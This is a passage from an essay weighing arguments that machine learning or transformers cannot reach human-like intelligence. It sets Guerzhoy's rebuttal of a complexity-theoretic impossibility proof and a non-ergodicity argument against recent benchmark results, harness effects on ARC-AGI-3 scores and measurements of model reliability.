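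If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples several times, testing the resulting programs on new examples and checking whether the best one beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance should not have an efficient solution, so the learning method should not exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which does not match human behaviour even approximately.

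Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this argument. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not involve people, so the proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a program can efficiently imitate. The proof shows that every efficient method fails on some source of this kind, but not that human behaviour is such a source. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; for example, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess.

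Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to a task neural networks learned in 2012, recognizing objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Since both tasks are learnable, the proof cannot establish its conclusion about human behaviour.

One possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long algorithms, and that learning may become easier if the data include the steps they write down, as it did for transformers in the parity problem. Leaving these steps out of the data can also make a problem impossible for reasons unrelated to human intelligence. For example, no method can learn to predict messages that someone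 has encrypted with a secret random key used only once.

As Guerzhoy acknowledges, the reply does not prove that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. A system whose bias suits human behaviour could learn it even if a blind search would take impractically long.

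Even if the theorem were successfully repaired, it would establish a limit on learnability, not on the expressivity of the transformer architecture. It covers every learning method, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists.

They also discount apparent successes, writing that if an AI system seems very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". Unless they say which test would be critical enough, no success can count against their conclusion. Appeals to scale have the same weakness when they don't specify how much scale is needed, because any transformer failure can then be attributed to insufficient scale.

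### The argument from a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith argue for a broader impossibility. They hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens over time along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5%, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

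Machine learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In a non-ergodic world they may not, so a small error in training does not guarantee a small error in use. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no training data can adequately represent human intelligence, and that machines will never match it.

The missing guarantee is a problem and explains why good test scores can be misleading, but it does not mean a model will fail. People also learn from a limited past and still cope with many new situations. To prove that success is impossible, the argument would have to show that no learning system can find regularities that still hold when circumstances change. The argument also applies equally to every kind of learned model, so it is not evidence of a limit specific to transformers.

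Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or descriptions had material flaws, and some tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. The benchmark could therefore overstate models' ability on some problems and understate it on others. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one.

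### What became of earlier failures

Even a failure that gets worse with size can reverse. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize, a research contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One task was to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. If someone accepts a 90% risk of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 and happens to win, the right answer is still no. But larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested 11 such tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Only four still showed a steady decline. On six others, including the betting task, performance fell and then rose with size.

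A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Raschka gives scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The higher score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

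| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with the higher score. The 99.9% does describe a model and a harness together, and if Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, it should be compared with 62.7%. But the harness preserves only what the model has already worked out. For the question of limits, the comparison between the two columns is the most useful because it involves a single model. Someone who had seen only the standard results might have concluded that Astra could not solve a third of the test, but most of those failures disappeared once the model could keep its earlier reasoning.

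Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter by December 2026. The winning score in that year's competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before.

Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about as fast. The best score was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI revised the problem set between the two scores, but that cannot plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

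These results refute many claims that language models cannot solve a certain kind of problem. They do not test the bounds on a single forward pass, because the systems write long chains of thought, make many separate calls and sometimes use tools. The TC0 bound is consistent with a model either failing an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle or solving it over hundreds of forward passes.

Apple's researchers reported a complete collapse in models' accuracy on puzzles, and reasoning models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes "intellectual whiplash" after these results. But such reversals don't prove that every remaining failure will disappear. Overturned failures are a biased sample, because a benchmark gets more attention when a model solves it than when models continue to fail.

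### What current sceptics can still point to

Marcus grants that Astra looks like a real advance. He also sees it as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world, because Astra wrote down the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in a compact notation of its own. His main question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A high benchmark score does not refute this claim about reliability.

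Kelly and colleagues at Google measured reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right on every repeated try and every close variant. A fall of this size needs no special explanation, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of five independent tries gets all five right 86% of the time, but someone who relies on the model every day will still encounter those errors.

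Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Kelly and colleagues' exam. They built the exam from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so Bowman's warning about such test sets applies, and the exact share may partly reflect how they chose the questions. They also found that additional reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, so a shortage of sequential steps probably doesn't explain most of the visual errors.

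The model may instead lose details when it converts a picture into vectors, and a longer chain of thought cannot recover them. Researchers could test this by giving the same model an exact description of the picture in words. If it then answers correctly, the problem lies in how it reads pictures. The cause could still be either the architecture of its vision component or its training, and researchers would have to retrain the same component on different data to find out which.
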